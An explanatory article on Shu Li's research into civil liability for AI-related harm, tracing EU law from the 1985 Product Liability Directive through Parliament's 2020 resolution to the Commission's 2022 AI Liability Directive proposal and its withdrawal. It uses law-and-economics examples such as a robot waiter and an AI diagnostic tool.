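# Shu Li on AI liability and the European Union's withdrawn AI Liability Directive

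## Liability law before the directive and the Parliament's 2020 resolution

Civil liability is the part of the law under which a person who has suffered harm can claim compensation from whoever must answer for it. Where the two sides have no contract with each other, the claim usually rests on tort law, and in the European Union tort law is still largely the business of each member state. Artificial intelligence has prompted two attempts to change that. In October 2020 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, for a regulation on civil liability for AI. In September 2022 the Commission proposed something narrower, the AI Liability Directive, and it formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a page that tracks the file. (A regulation applies directly throughout the EU, while a directive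 obliges member states to adjust their own laws.)

Shu Li has written about both attempts. Li studied law in China and began a doctorate on the economics of tort law in Rotterdam in 2015, according to Erasmus School of Law's *In conversation with Shu Li*. After postdoctoral research on AI liability at the University of Helsinki, Li became an assistant professor at Erasmus School of Law. Four co-authored papers are most relevant here. Li, Faure and Havu worked out which parties should face which kind of liability in *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm* (2022), and Faure and Li asked whether the law should require AI operators to insure in *Artificial Intelligence and (Compulsory) Insurance* (2022). Li and Schütte examined the Commission's proposal in *The Proposed EU Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive* (2024), and Li and Faure returned to insurance in *The insurability of AI-related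 risks* (2025). Another article by Li and Faure, *Does the EU Need an Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive?* (2025), is relevant to the withdrawal.

### What a victim has to prove

Faure and Li imagine a robot waiter that decides for itself when to move and where to put the plates down. It collapses, and the falling plates ruin a guest's dress and burn her skin. Under fault-based liability, the restaurant owner owes her compensation only if the owner failed to take the care the law required, for example by ignoring the instructions. Under strict liability, the owner pays even after doing everything right.

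Under either rule the guest must prove damage of a kind the law compensates. Burns and a spoiled dress qualify everywhere in Europe, but some countries give little or no tort protection against purely financial loss. In a fault claim she must also prove what a careful owner would have done and that this owner did less. If she sues the robot's producer under product liability law, she must prove a defect in the robot instead of a fault. In every case she must prove causation, the link between her injury and the fault, the defect or the risk for which the defendant is responsible. If she can't, she loses, however careless the defendant was. Causation is easier to prove under strict liability for a dangerous activity, because she only has to show that the activity's risk materialised and hurt her.

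Faure and Li vary the story to show how much liability depends on facts that the guest, who saw only a robot fall over, cannot see. The guest's claim is most likely against the developer if the software contained a design error, or against the owner if the owner used the robot for a purpose it was never meant for.

The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, a group of outside advisers to the Commission, illustrated the difficulty in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019) with a smoke detector that stays silent during a fire. Faulty wiring is visible, but finding a firmware error requires analysing the code and how it suits the hardware. Machine learning makes the cause harder to find because the system's behaviour may depend on data it has collected since it started running. Tracing how an input led to an output can be slow and expensive,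 and the victim has to decide whether to pay for that work before anyone can estimate her chances of success.

Besides the evidence problem that this kind of opacity creates, autonomy makes it hard to apply the idea of fault, which courts developed for human conduct. A developer may have used the best knowledge available at launch, but the system may later respond to a new situation in a way that no person chose. It is then unclear what duty anyone broke. Li and colleagues expect more accidents in which every party behaved properly, and under fault-based liability the victim bears the loss in those cases.

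When several parties are involved, the victim also has to choose a defendant before knowing who caused the harm. The experts gave the example of a self-driving car that hits a tree. The cause may be the hardware, the original software, false data from an outside source, a bad update from a third party, the owner's failure to install a good update, or some combination of these.

### The 1985 directive and national tort law

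The Product Liability Directive of 1985 was the only general EU law that dealt with accidents involving AI. It made producers strictly liable for death, personal injury and damage to consumer property caused by a defective product. A product was defective if it was less safe than people were entitled to expect. The victim had to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the producer had been careless.

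Its drafters had in mind physical goods that a factory makes, sells and then no longer controls. They defined products as movable objects, plus electricity. It was unclear whether this definition covered software, and lawyers debated whether to include software built into a device but exclude software downloaded separately. According to Li and colleagues, the national laws of most member states did not treat digital goods as products. So the burned guest could probably sue the robot's manufacturer, but perhaps not a firm that had supplied only the program.

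The directive also assessed defects as of the moment the producer put the product into circulation. This left out defects introduced by later updates, and producers had no duty to monitor products after sale. Most member states allowed the development risk defence, which freed a producer from liability if it showed that scientific and technical knowledge at the time of marketing was not advanced enough to reveal the defect. Producers would probably plead this defence more often for systems that keep learning after sale.

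For everything else victims depended on national law, which the Expert Group found varied widely. Liability generally required fault, which the victim had to prove, but Bulgaria, Estonia, Hungary and Slovakia presumed fault in all cases. Italy, Croatia and the Czech Republic had broad rules on dangerous activities; other countries imposed strict liability only for risks named in a statute. German law made the keeper of a vehicle strictly liable for accidents, while Malta relied on fault. Most continental systems traditionally required proof to near certainty, but common law countries required only a probability above 50 per cent. When nobody could tell which of several possible causes had produced the harm, most systems held all the potential wrongdoers liable together and a minority held none of them liable. The same robot accident could therefore lead to full compensation in one country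 and none in another.

### What the Expert Group recommended

The Commission set up the Expert Group in 2018, and its new technologies formation reported in 2019. The formation's members thought existing laws gave victims at least basic protection. They wanted adjustments but saw no need to give AI systems legal personality, because a person or company could always be held responsible for the harm AI caused.

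They recommended that producers be strictly liable for defects in both tangible and digital products. This liability should cover defects that appeared after sale, for as long as the producer controlled the updates, and the development risk defence should be abolished. If proving a defect would be disproportionately difficult or costly, the producer should have to prove that there was no defect.

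The experts reserved strict operator liability for technology that typically threatens significant harm and runs in non-private places, such as AI-driven robots in public spaces. They placed it on the person who controls the risk and benefits from the operation. They also distinguished between two kinds of operator, a distinction that later texts adopted. The frontend operator decides on the use of the technology and benefits from it, while the backend operator continuously defines its features and supplies essential support. If an accident involved both, the one with more control should be strictly liable.

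Other users would remain liable only for fault, with duties to choose a suitable system, monitor it and maintain it. The experts thought victims should generally still have to prove causation, although courts might ease that burden after weighing factors such as how likely the technology was to have contributed to the harm and how well its workings could be understood afterwards. The burden of proving fault should shift to the defendant if proving it would be disproportionately difficult and costly, or if the defendant had broken a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. A defendant who could not produce records that the system should have kept would face a rebuttable presumption on the point those records would have settled. The experts also considered compulsory insurance more suitable the more serious or frequent the harm and the less able the operator was to pay.

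### The 2020 resolution

The European Parliament cannot propose EU legislation itself, but it can ask the Commission to do so. Its *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) is such a request, with a complete draft regulation attached. Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right European People's Party, wrote the resolution, which Parliament adopted on 20 October 2020 by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions.

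The draft covered claims against operators. Producers would remain under the Product Liability Directive, which Parliament wanted the Commission to revise so that "producer" included developers, programmers, service providers and backend operators. Parliament justified the focus on operators by comparing them with car owners, since operators control a risk and are often the first party a victim can identify.

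Article 3 of the draft defines a frontend operator as anyone who exercises a degree of control over a risk connected with the system's operation and benefits from that operation, as the restaurant owner does. A backend operator continuously defines the features of the technology and provides data and essential support, as a company would if it ran the robot's navigation from the cloud. The draft covers backend operators only where the Product Liability Directive does not already cover them.

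**The high-risk list (Articles 3 and 4).** A system is high-risk if, operating autonomously, it has a significant potential to cause harm that strikes at random and exceeds what people can reasonably expect. This depends on how severe and likely the harm is, how autonomous the system is, and the context of use. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, contrasts strangers on a public square with patients in surgery or customers at a demonstration in a small shop, who have usually agreed to the use of the system. Customers served by a robot waiter seem closer to the second group. However, Article 4(2) calls for an exhaustive list of high-risk systems in an annex, rather than case-by-case decisions under the definition. The Commission would review the list at least every six months and could amend it, with changes taking effect six months after adoption. Parliament left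 the annex empty, so the resolution names no high-risk systems.

Paragraph 21 of the resolution adds an exception for systems that the Commission has not yet assessed. If such a system causes repeated incidents with serious harm, its operator should be strictly liable, and any later listing should apply retroactively from the first proven incident. Parliament did not include this exception in the draft articles.

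Article 4 would make the operator of a listed system strictly liable for any harm caused by an activity, device or process that the system drives. The operator could not avoid liability by proving due diligence or by arguing that the system acted autonomously, but would not be liable for harm caused by force majeure, meaning an overwhelming outside event. The regulation would prevail over conflicting national rules on which AI systems attract strict liability.

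**Compensation and time limits (Articles 5 to 7).** The operator of a high-risk system pays at most €2 million for death or injury to health, and at most €1 million for damage to property or for significant immaterial harm that leads to a verifiable economic loss. When one operation of one system harms several people, these limits apply to their combined compensation, and awards that together exceed the limit are reduced in proportion. Four bystanders with injury claims of €1 million each would therefore receive €500,000 each. Claims for personal injury lapse after 30 years. Claims for property damage or immaterial harm lapse ten years after the loss or 30 years after the operation that caused it, whichever comes first.

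For **all other systems** (Articles 8 and 9), liability depends on fault, which the operator has to disprove. Under Article 8(2), the operator can show that someone activated the system without the operator's knowledge, despite all reasonable and necessary precautions. Alternatively, the operator can show due diligence, which means having selected a suitable system, put it properly into operation, monitored it and regularly installed all available updates. A recital would ease this burden, for example by presuming careful selection if the operator chose a certified system, and by making the duties lighter for consumers than for professionals.

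Article 8(2) shifts the burden of proving fault but does not presume that the AI system caused the harm. Article 8(1) makes that causal link a condition of liability, and the resolution and its recitals describe the rule only as a "presumption of fault". The guest would still have to prove that the robot's activity burned her, and the owner would then have to prove due care. The draft is less explicit about the link between the owner's carelessness and the injury. Since the owner avoids liability only by proving that the harm occurred without fault, doubt about that link would seem to count against the owner. The Commission's 2022 proposal instead included a rebuttable presumption of causality.

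Parliament thus went further than the Expert Group, which had wanted the burden of proving fault to shift only in particular circumstances. If a hacker or other third party causes harm by interfering with the system and is untraceable or has no money, the operator must still compensate the victim. Producers must also cooperate and provide information on request, as far as the significance of the claim warrants. National law governs the amount of compensation and the time limits, so the caps of Article 5 do not apply.

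**Several parties (Articles 10 to 12).** If the victim's own conduct contributed to the harm, the operator's liability falls accordingly, and if the victim alone was to blame, the operator is not liable. Where a system has more than one operator, all are jointly and severally liable, so the victim can claim the whole sum from any of them. The experts had wanted strict liability to rest on the operator with more control. Under Parliament's draft, control affects only how the operators divide the compensation among themselves. An operator who has paid the victim in full can recover shares from the others in proportion to the control each had over the risk, and if one of them cannot pay, the rest cover the shortfall. An operator who has paid can also seek recovery from the producer of a defective system under product liability law.

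Article 4(4) of Parliament's proposal would require the frontend operator of a high-risk system to hold enough liability insurance to cover the compensation set out in Articles 5 and 6. The backend operator would have to cover its services through business or product liability insurance. Existing compulsory policies would suffice if they covered the same amounts. Operators of other systems would not have to insure. Parliament acknowledged that insurers had little claims data and that uncertainty could make premiums prohibitive, and it asked the Commission to work with the industry on affordable cover. It rejected a publicly funded EU scheme to fill gaps in insurance. For exceptional cases, such as a mass accident with losses far above the caps, it encouraged member states to set up temporary compensation funds.

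## Who should be strictly liable: the 2022 analysis by Li, Faure and Havu

While Parliament concentrated on operators, Li and colleagues ask in *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm* which rules would give everyone involved good reasons to prevent accidents. They judge a rule by its effect on social welfare, roughly the value of an activity minus the cost of precautions and accidents, and leave aside how wealth is distributed.

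### Care level and activity level

Their model comes from Steven Shavell, an American scholar of law and economics. It distinguishes how carefully a party acts each time (the care level) from how often or how intensively the party acts (the activity level).

A party takes the right amount of care when one more euro of precautions would reduce expected harm by exactly one euro. Expected harm is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. If courts require this level of care, both fault-based and strict liability give people a reason to take it. Under fault-based liability, they avoid paying compensation by meeting the standard. Under strict liability, they pay for every accident, so they take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Victims need a reason to be careful too, so the model combines strict liability with a defence based on the victim's own carelessness.

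The activity level is harder to control because outsiders can rarely observe how often someone does something or how much they gain from it. Even careful activity leaves some risk, which the victim bears under fault-based liability and the injurer bears under strict liability. Only the party that bears this risk has a reason to cut back on the activity, so neither rule can make both sides limit it.

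This example uses made-up numbers, not figures from the paper. An operator can use a machine up to four times, and each further use is worth less than the one before. The operator spends €10 on care for each use, which still leaves bystanders with €50 of expected harm.

| Use | Value to the operator | Cost of care | Remaining expected harm | Net social value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €100 | €10 | €50 | €40 |
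| 2 | €80 | €10 | €50 | €20 |
| 3 | €50 | €10 | €50 | −€10 |
| 4 | €30 | €10 | €50 | −€30 |

Under fault-based liability, a careful operator pays only the €10 and gains from every use, so all four go ahead, for a net social value of €20. Under strict liability, the operator expects to pay €60 per use and stops after two, for a net social value of €60. If the remaining harm is only €5 per use, all four uses are worthwhile and go ahead under both rules, for a net social value of €200.

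Strict liability is therefore most useful when an activity stays dangerous despite proper care. Li and colleagues warn that for other activities, it may do little except discourage valuable ones. Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2022) explain in *The Law and Economics of AI Liability* that this could happen because an operator who pays for all the harm may not receive all the benefits. For instance, safer cars protect other road users. Suppose each use in the table also brings €30 of benefits to people who pay nothing for them. The four uses under fault-based liability are then together worth €140 to society, compared with €120 for the two uses under strict liability.

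Li and colleagues also consider who can best bear a loss. Welfare rises when the risk moves from people who fear large losses to parties that can spread them, such as businesses that can raise prices. But insurance can also spread losses, so Li and colleagues give priority to deterrence where insurance is available.

### Developers and backend operators

Li, Faure and Havu compare AI developers with industrial manufacturers. Manufacturers decide how a product works and hold the test results, and they can pass accident costs on to customers. Distributors and users cannot change the design, so they are normally liable only when at fault. An AI developer may likewise be the only party able to accurately judge an algorithm's usefulness and risks, and it is often a business with assets. Li and colleagues therefore favour strict liability for developers, either under product liability law or under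 a separate regime.

Li, Faure and Havu limit a developer's strict liability to risks it could have predicted from the state of knowledge. A developer cannot adjust its design or output to a danger nobody could have foreseen, so making it pay would prevent few accidents and could deter much useful development. They accept that a developer who controls updates should bear some of the risk of failing to provide them in time, but they apply the same limit there, taking into account that the state of knowledge advances over time.

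Li, Faure and Havu think the only argument for going further is that developers can spread losses better than victims can. They see this as a matter of compensation and recommend mechanisms separate from liability law. But they do not design one, so someone harmed by an unforeseeable error might receive nothing under their rules.

Buiten and colleagues would limit producers' liability in another way. They accept that even a well-functioning AI system will sometimes cause harm, and would ask what error rate is acceptable across all systems running the same algorithm. A producer would not be liable for every accident within that rate. Under the kind of strict liability that Li and colleagues favour, a developer would still pay for such an accident if the risk was predictable.

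Li and colleagues argue that backend operators should also be strictly liable, whatever the system's risk class. A self-driving car, for example, depends on data providers, cloud services, road managers and satellite navigation, and a failure in one of these services can make the whole system fail. The services are often hard to separate from the system itself. The authors conclude that backend operators help create the system, much as developers do, and that it would be strange to treat the two differently.

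This step fits the model less well. Li, Faure and Havu's case for strict liability depends on serious harm remaining even after proper care, but a company that supplies maps to robot vacuum cleaners creates little danger of that kind. They rely instead on the company's similarity to a developer. If the remaining harm is small, strict liability will cost the company little, although the problem of uncaptured benefits remains.

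### Frontend operators

Li, Faure and Havu would make frontend operators liable for fault by default. They would impose strict liability only if the operator has substantial control over the system and the use is ultrahazardous, meaning that it can cause severe harm even when the operator takes proper care. National laws already treat keepers of dangerous animals, hazardous substances and vehicles in a similar way. The restaurant owner with the robot waiter would almost certainly remain liable only for fault.

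This assumes that courts can work out what careful use of an AI system looks like. Buiten and colleagues are less confident. If courts demand too much or too little care, operators will take the wrong precautions. It is also unclear when a person should overrule a system designed to improve on human judgement. Strict liability avoids the problem because courts do not have to decide how much care was right. Even so, Buiten and colleagues would consider it for operators only in particular sectors or applications, since AI often replaces something more dangerous.

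Li and colleagues leave lawmakers to define "ultrahazardous". They would not exclude a risk merely because tort law has trouble compensating for the harm, as it does with purely financial loss. This brings them close to Wendehorst, who argues in a book chapter on AI liability that threats to fundamental rights are specific to AI and that liability law has hardly dealt with them. She would build on the safety rules in the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, which was still a Commission proposal when she and Li's group wrote. Li and colleagues rely on the severity of the risk and do not propose basing liability on breaches of those rules.

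They also cite Wendehorst for the principle that victims of the same type of accident deserve equal treatment whether or not AI was involved. They accept this as a principle of compensation, but say it does not require the same liability rule for every party that contributed to the accident.

### Comparison with the 2020 resolution

Li and colleagues agree with Parliament's basic rule that frontend operators should be strictly liable for high-risk systems and liable only for fault with the rest. They worry that the list of high-risk systems might become too long. Lawmakers have traditionally reserved the high-risk category for a few things, such as dangerous chemicals and nuclear power plants. The draft AI Act covered a wide range of applications, and using its list to fill Parliament's empty annex would make strict liability much more common.

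They disagree with Parliament's use of the same high-risk test for **backend operators**. They prefer another idea in the resolution, treating backend operators as producers under product liability law. But claimants would then have to prove a defect, and unless lawmakers made that easier, backend operators would escape liability for some of the losses they cause.

Wagner (2021), in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, criticises the backend category because it creates needless friction with the Product Liability Directive. The disagreement with Li and colleagues is smaller than it seems, because they care about the incentive that liability creates rather than what it is called, and could accept product liability if victims did not struggle to prove a defect.

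Li and colleagues also object to **dividing liability by degree of control**. A navigation provider is always well placed to prevent failures in its own service, however much control the driver has over the car. The objection applies most directly to the Expert Group's proposal, but dividing the final compensation bill by control, as Parliament wanted, has a similar effect, because an operator takes precautions according to what it expects to pay in the end. If it has 20 per cent of the control, it may expect to bear only 20 per cent of the loss, even when its own service failed.

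For the same reason, Li, Faure and Havu reject the search for one "appropriate party" to bear the loss. Several parties can influence the same risk, and each needs an incentive to reduce it.

Finally, they doubt that **a single EU rule for all sectors** can work for frontend operators. Even for cars, the engineering organisation SAE International defines six levels of automation, which leave the driver with very different amounts of control. Li and colleagues want lawmakers to decide sector by sector, based on evidence. They acknowledge that different national laws create uncertainty and expense, but say a new EU rule could clash with each country's existing rules on dangerous activities.

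Wagner shares that concern and adds that Parliament's fault-based rule for ordinary AI would force some member states to withdraw more generous protection. Buiten and colleagues also favour a sectoral approach. Vehicles and medical devices already have their own rules, and most other AI systems are not dangerous enough for strict liability. If few systems fall outside these two groups, a general EU regime may not be worth having.

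### One defendant or several

Bertolini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about how many parties should be liable. Bertolini wants one clearly identified operator to be strictly liable for harm caused by a high-risk system. This would be the business that controlled the system, benefited from it and was the last to deal with the victim. It would pay first and could then recover money from others in the supply chain. The only fixed defence would be force majeure, with a possible exception for totally reckless victims, and compensation would not be capped. Bertolini had already proposed a single entry point for litigation in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2020).

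Bertolini illustrates the problem with a driver who has an AI-controlled prosthetic arm and dies when the car leaves the road. The driver may have made a mistake or missed a maintenance appointment, the arm may have misread a nerve signal, or a technician may have serviced it badly. Joint and several liability does not help if the family cannot show which of these risks led to the crash, because a maintenance company is not liable for an accident unrelated to maintenance. Making every operator liable regardless of the cause would solve that problem, but each would then have to insure against the whole risk.

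The 2025 study is less strict about having a single defendant than its summary suggests. To match the AI Act, Bertolini would also accept, and in places prefers, holding both the provider and the deployer liable. The provider markets the system under its own name, and the deployer uses it professionally. People who use AI privately would not count as deployers.

Bertolini agrees with Li and colleagues that strict liability suits dangerous systems, and regards rules for specific types of application as more precise than general ones. They disagree about frontend operators, such as a hospital using a high-risk diagnostic system. Under Bertolini's rule, the hospital could be strictly liable even if it had little influence over the system's decisions. Li and colleagues would require proof of the hospital's fault and put strict liability on the developer and the backend operators.

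Neither arrangement gives every party ideal incentives. Buiten and colleagues consider two firms whose precautions work only together, such as the makers of a car's sensors and its software. The probability of a €1 million accident is 5 per cent if either firm is careless and 3 per cent if both are careful, so their combined care prevents €20,000 of expected harm. If the firms split the compensation equally, each saves only €10,000 by being careful. To extend the example, suppose precautions cost one firm €12,000 and the other €5,000. The total of €17,000 is less than the harm prevented, but the first firm will not take its precautions because they cost more than the €10,000 it would save.

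One solution is to charge each careless firm €400,000 after an accident. If the probability of an accident is 5 per cent, each firm expects to pay €20,000, the full cost of its carelessness. But courts would have to know both probabilities and which firm had been careless, and such information is hard to obtain about AI. Without it, strict liability for both developers and backend operators may produce too little care if they split the damages. Li and colleagues do not decide whether the parties should be liable separately or jointly.

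Bertolini's proposal for a single defendant does not solve this either. Buiten and colleagues show that when one firm is liable and passes part of the cost to another by contract, each again bears only part of the loss. If the defendant tries to recover the full amount from whoever caused the accident, someone still has to find the cause. Victims would benefit, though, because a business with many similar claims can afford that investigation more easily than an injured person can. Lawmakers could combine the two proposals by giving the victim one defendant and letting that defendant recover from developers and backend operators without proving fault. The remaining dispute would be over losses that the frontend operator cannot pass on.

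### Does liability deter?

Bertolini's most serious challenge to Li's position is that product liability has no measurable effect on safety. If that is right, the argument about care and activity levels matters much less in practice. Bertolini points to a US law that protected makers of small aircraft from product liability claims. Twenty years later, the number of accidents had not changed. Americans also bring tens of thousands of product liability cases a year, compared with 798 across 25 EU countries between 2000 and 2016, yet it is implausible that European products are that much safer. Bertolini thinks safety regulation and reputation do more to make products safe, citing the market's reaction to the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

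This evidence is weaker than it first appears. The American law, the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994, only bars claims over aircraft more than 18 years old, so manufacturers still had reason to worry about claims over newer ones. The European figures come from a system in which claimants must prove a defect and seldom sue, so they are weak evidence of how companies would behave if they had to pay for every accident. Reputation may also matter less to a data provider whose name the victim never learns than to Boeing.

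Li and colleagues argue from theory and offer no accident data of their own. Where regulators already enforce strict safety standards, liability could add little deterrence. The choice would then depend mainly on who can bear the loss, which a hospital can usually do better than a patient. That would favour Bertolini's treatment of professional operators.

### When frontend operators lose control

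Li and colleagues assume that AI will not be fully autonomous in the foreseeable future, so users' behaviour still matters. But under their rules, frontend operators bear less liability as automation increases. Once an operator no longer has substantial control, it is not strictly liable, even for an ultrahazardous use. It can still be liable for fault, but mainly for failing to maintain or update the system. More responsibility moves to developers and backend operators.

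Li and colleagues say that, because of these remaining duties, the "driver" of an autonomous vehicle will never be a mere passenger. But Bertolini notes that since July 2021 German law has allowed some vehicles to operate in defined areas with no driver on board. The frontend operator of such a vehicle is more likely to be a company running a fleet.

Such a company may have no influence over how a car brakes, but it decides whether to run ten cars or a thousand. This decision sets the activity level, which is the main reason for strict liability in Li's model. Buiten and colleagues similarly argue that even with a highly autonomous system, the operator chooses whether and how to use it, and benefits from doing so. Li's requirement of substantial control could therefore exempt operators from strict liability when the main thing they still control is how much they use the system.

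Charging per use could solve part of this problem. In the example with four uses, if the developer is strictly liable and charges the operator €50 per use to cover the expected harm, the operator will stop after two uses, as it would if it were strictly liable itself. But if the developer instead includes €200 in a single purchase price, each further use costs the operator only €10 in care, so it will go ahead with all four. Li's allocation therefore works better for systems that operators pay for by the trip or by the hour than for those they buy outright.

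Courts would also have to work out how much control the operator really had. Buiten and colleagues expect developers to avoid liability by not marketing products as fully autonomous and by filling manuals with warnings to supervise them. They suggest "autonomy labels", similar to European energy labels, that would show buyers how much supervision a system needs and help courts divide responsibility after an accident.

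## The Commission's 2022 proposal, Li's criticism and the withdrawal

On 28 September 2022 the Commission answered Parliament's request with two proposals. One would replace the Product Liability Directive of 1985. The other, the AI Liability Directive, would make it easier for victims to prove fault claims they already had under national law. It left out the strict liability that Parliament had wanted for operators of high-risk systems.

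According to the European Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022), private individuals would use product liability law to claim from manufacturers for death, injury, damaged property and lost data. The AI Liability Directive would help both people and companies claim from anyone whose fault had influenced an AI system, for any damage that national law compensates, including discrimination and breaches of privacy.

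### Which claims the proposal covered

The proposal covered only fault-based claims, other than those for breach of contract, where an AI system's output, or its failure to produce one, caused the damage. Li and Schütte apply these conditions to a patient who is misdiagnosed after a doctor consults an AI diagnostic tool. The proposal covered three of the patient's five possible claims.

| Claim | Covered? | Reason |
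|---|---|---|
| Against the tool's provider, under strict product liability | No | The claim does not rest on fault |
| Against the provider, for fault | Yes | Careless design can affect the output |
| Against the hospital, for fault such as poor supervision | Yes | Poor supervision can affect the output |
| Against a doctor who drew the wrong conclusion from the tool's advice | No | The mistake came after the output |
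| Against a doctor who used the tool wrongly and so got bad advice | Yes | The mistake affected the output |

The two claims against doctors differ only in when the mistake happened. The European Commission reasoned that if a person merely takes a system's advice into account and then acts, causation is no harder to prove than in a case without AI. But the patient may not know whether the doctor misread a sound result or operated the tool badly, and therefore whether the directive applies. The claim against the hospital is also less secure than it appears in the table, because poor supervision may let a bad output pass without influencing it.

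Claimants would sometimes have had to choose between strict liability and the directive's help with evidence. Someone hit by an autonomous car in Germany can hold its keeper strictly liable, but the directive would have helped only if the victim sued the keeper for fault instead. A customer in Germany could have used the directive against the company that supplied an AI system, but a customer in France could not, because French law rules out a tort claim between parties to a contract.

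The directive would have set only minimum standards, so member states could have kept rules that were better for victims, such as a full reversal of the burden of proof. This avoided Wagner's objection that Parliament's draft would override such rules.

### Court-ordered disclosure (Article 3)

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs of their operation, but it gives injured people no right to see them. Article 3 of the proposed directive would have let courts order the provider (broadly Li's developer) or the deployer (broadly the frontend operator) to disclose such evidence. Courts could not have ordered disclosure from a firm without duties under the AI Act. That would probably have left out some of the backend operators, such as suppliers of map data, that Li, Faure and Havu wanted to make strictly liable.

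A patient already suing the hospital could ask the court for the hospital's records. The court would order only what was necessary and proportionate to the claim, and would have to protect trade secrets. If the provider held the logs but was not a defendant, the patient would first have to make all proportionate attempts to get the evidence from the hospital. A patient who had not yet sued anyone would have to ask the provider or deployer directly, be refused, and then give the court enough facts to make a claim plausible.

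If a defendant ignored the court's order to disclose evidence, the court would presume the breach of the duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove, though the defendant could rebut this presumption. Refusing a request before any court had made an order would not trigger the presumption.

### The presumed causal link (Article 4)

Suppose the hospital gave the tool scans of poor quality, the tool missed a tumour, and treatment started too late. The patient has to prove that the hospital was at fault and that the missed tumour led to the harm. In between lies a step that may be impossible to prove from outside, namely that the poor scans made the tool miss the tumour. Article 4 allowed the court to presume only this middle step, on three conditions:

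1. The defendant breached a duty of care meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. The claimant could prove the breach, or the court could presume it because the defendant had ignored a disclosure order.
2. The breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output. Li and Schütte give poor data governance as a breach that could do so, and failure to register a system as one that could not.
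3. The claimant proved that the output, or the lack of one, caused the damage.

For high-risk systems, only breaches of certain duties in the AI Act counted. Providers' duties covered areas such as data quality, transparency, human oversight and accuracy. Deployers had to follow the instructions, monitor the system and use suitable input data where they controlled it. If the conditions were met, the court had to presume the link unless the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise to prove it. The Commission hoped that this exception would encourage companies to keep good records and disclose them.

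With other systems, the court would presume the link only if it found that proving it would be excessively difficult for the claimant. The presumption would apply to people using AI privately only if they had materially interfered with the system's operation, or had failed to set its operating conditions when they were required and able to do so. Every defendant could rebut the presumption.

### Why the Commission postponed strict liability

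The Commission compared three options: easing the burden of proof, easing it and also introducing strict liability with compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI, or easing it first and reviewing the need for strict liability later. It chose the third. In a consultation that drew 233 responses, consumer organisations, academic institutions and members of the public had strongly supported strict liability, but most businesses called it disproportionate. The Commission also argued that AI products capable of endangering the public at large were not yet widely available.

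The proposal was close to Li, Faure and Havu's position on frontend operators, most of whom they would have kept under fault-based liability. It did less for their other aims, because it created no new duty to compensate and backend operators would still have been liable only for what national law treated as fault, or for a defect under product liability law.

### Li and Schütte's objections

Li and Schütte regard the proposed AI Liability Directive as procedural law, despite its title. They accept that disclosure could help victims see more of the information that companies must store, but they question how much easier claims would become.

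A breach of a duty of care is enough to trigger the presumption of a causal link, but to win, the patient must also prove fault as national law defines it. Some countries require personal blame in addition to a breach. A court there could presume that the hospital's breach led to the wrong output and still dismiss the claim. According to the Commission's explanatory memorandum, a court could presume fault when a defendant ignores a disclosure order, but the presumption in Article 3 covers only non-compliance with a duty of care. Li and Schütte therefore expect its effect to vary from country to country.

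Third parties faced no penalty under the proposal if they refused to disclose evidence. The presumption of non-compliance applied only to defendants, so it would not help the patient if the diagnostic tool's provider was not a party to the case and withheld the logs. Li and Schütte see no way to resolve this deadlock. The gap would matter less in countries whose courts can fine anyone who disobeys an order, but the proposal did not require member states to provide for fines.

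They also identify a circular problem. The directive would have applied only if an AI system had caused the damage, and a claimant might have needed the undisclosed evidence to show that it had. This objection is stronger against Article 4, which would have required the claimant to prove that the output caused the damage, than against Article 3. Article 3 concerned systems that claimants suspected of causing damage and asked for facts that made a claim plausible, so a court could have ordered disclosure before anyone had proved causation.

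Much would have depended on how courts read phrases such as "reasonably likely" and "all proportionate attempts". The Court of Justice of the European Union would have had final authority over their meaning, but it answers such questions only when a national court refers a case to it, which can take years. Even determining whose conduct influenced an output can be hard. An autonomous car may learn from data collected while its owner drives at night or in extreme weather, and Li and Schütte ask whether an accident that follows is due to the driver's fault.

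### Whether the EU should harmonise AI liability

Li and Schütte are also sceptical of the second stage, in which the Commission might have added strict liability. Member states disagree about which activities are dangerous enough for it, and about compensation for non-material harm. Li and Schütte also foresee a conflict with product liability law. If the law imposed strict liability for risky systems, without proof of a defect, and fault-based liability for the rest, makers of less risky systems might escape the strict liability they already bear for defective products. But lawmakers could prevent this by leaving product liability claims untouched, as the 2022 proposal did.

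Li and Schütte end by asking whether the EU needs common rules on AI liability at all. Differences between national laws do not justify harmonisation by themselves, because harmonisation also has drawbacks. They would look for stronger reasons, such as harm that crosses borders or countries competing for business by lowering protection. They leave the question open, and Li and Faure later used it as the title of their 2025 article.

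The Commission answered that businesses would otherwise face 27 liability regimes, a particular burden for small companies. It estimated that its approach would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market in 2025. Yet under the proposal, a company selling in several countries would still have faced different national definitions of fault, causation and damage. This weakens the Commission's case for the proposal, though not necessarily the case for a more ambitious law.

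Other scholars shared many of these criticisms but drew a different conclusion. Noto La Diega and Bezerra (2024), in *Can there be responsible AI without AI liability?*, value the proposal as the first attempt to harmonise general tort law in response to AI. They consider liability essential because the AI Act relies on assessing risks in advance, which becomes harder as systems grow less predictable. For the same reason, they think making fault easier to prove is not enough, and they suggest that the EU harmonise towards strict liability. Philipp Hacker, whom Li and Schütte cite, called the Commission's approach half-hearted and drew lessons from this criticism for better rules.

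Li and Schütte, citing Wagner, write that strict product liability may not cover non-material harm, so a victim may have to seek compensation for it under fault-based national law. The proposal would have made those claims easier to prove, and improving product liability law does not replace that help.

### The withdrawal

Parliament and the member states put the proposal aside until they had finished the AI Act. In July 2024 the Commission circulated an updated text that matched the Act's final wording. A study for Parliament, published on 19 September 2024, recommended going further. According to the European Parliament, it proposed covering general-purpose AI and software, discussed combining fault-based and strict liability, and favoured replacing the directive with a regulation on software liability.

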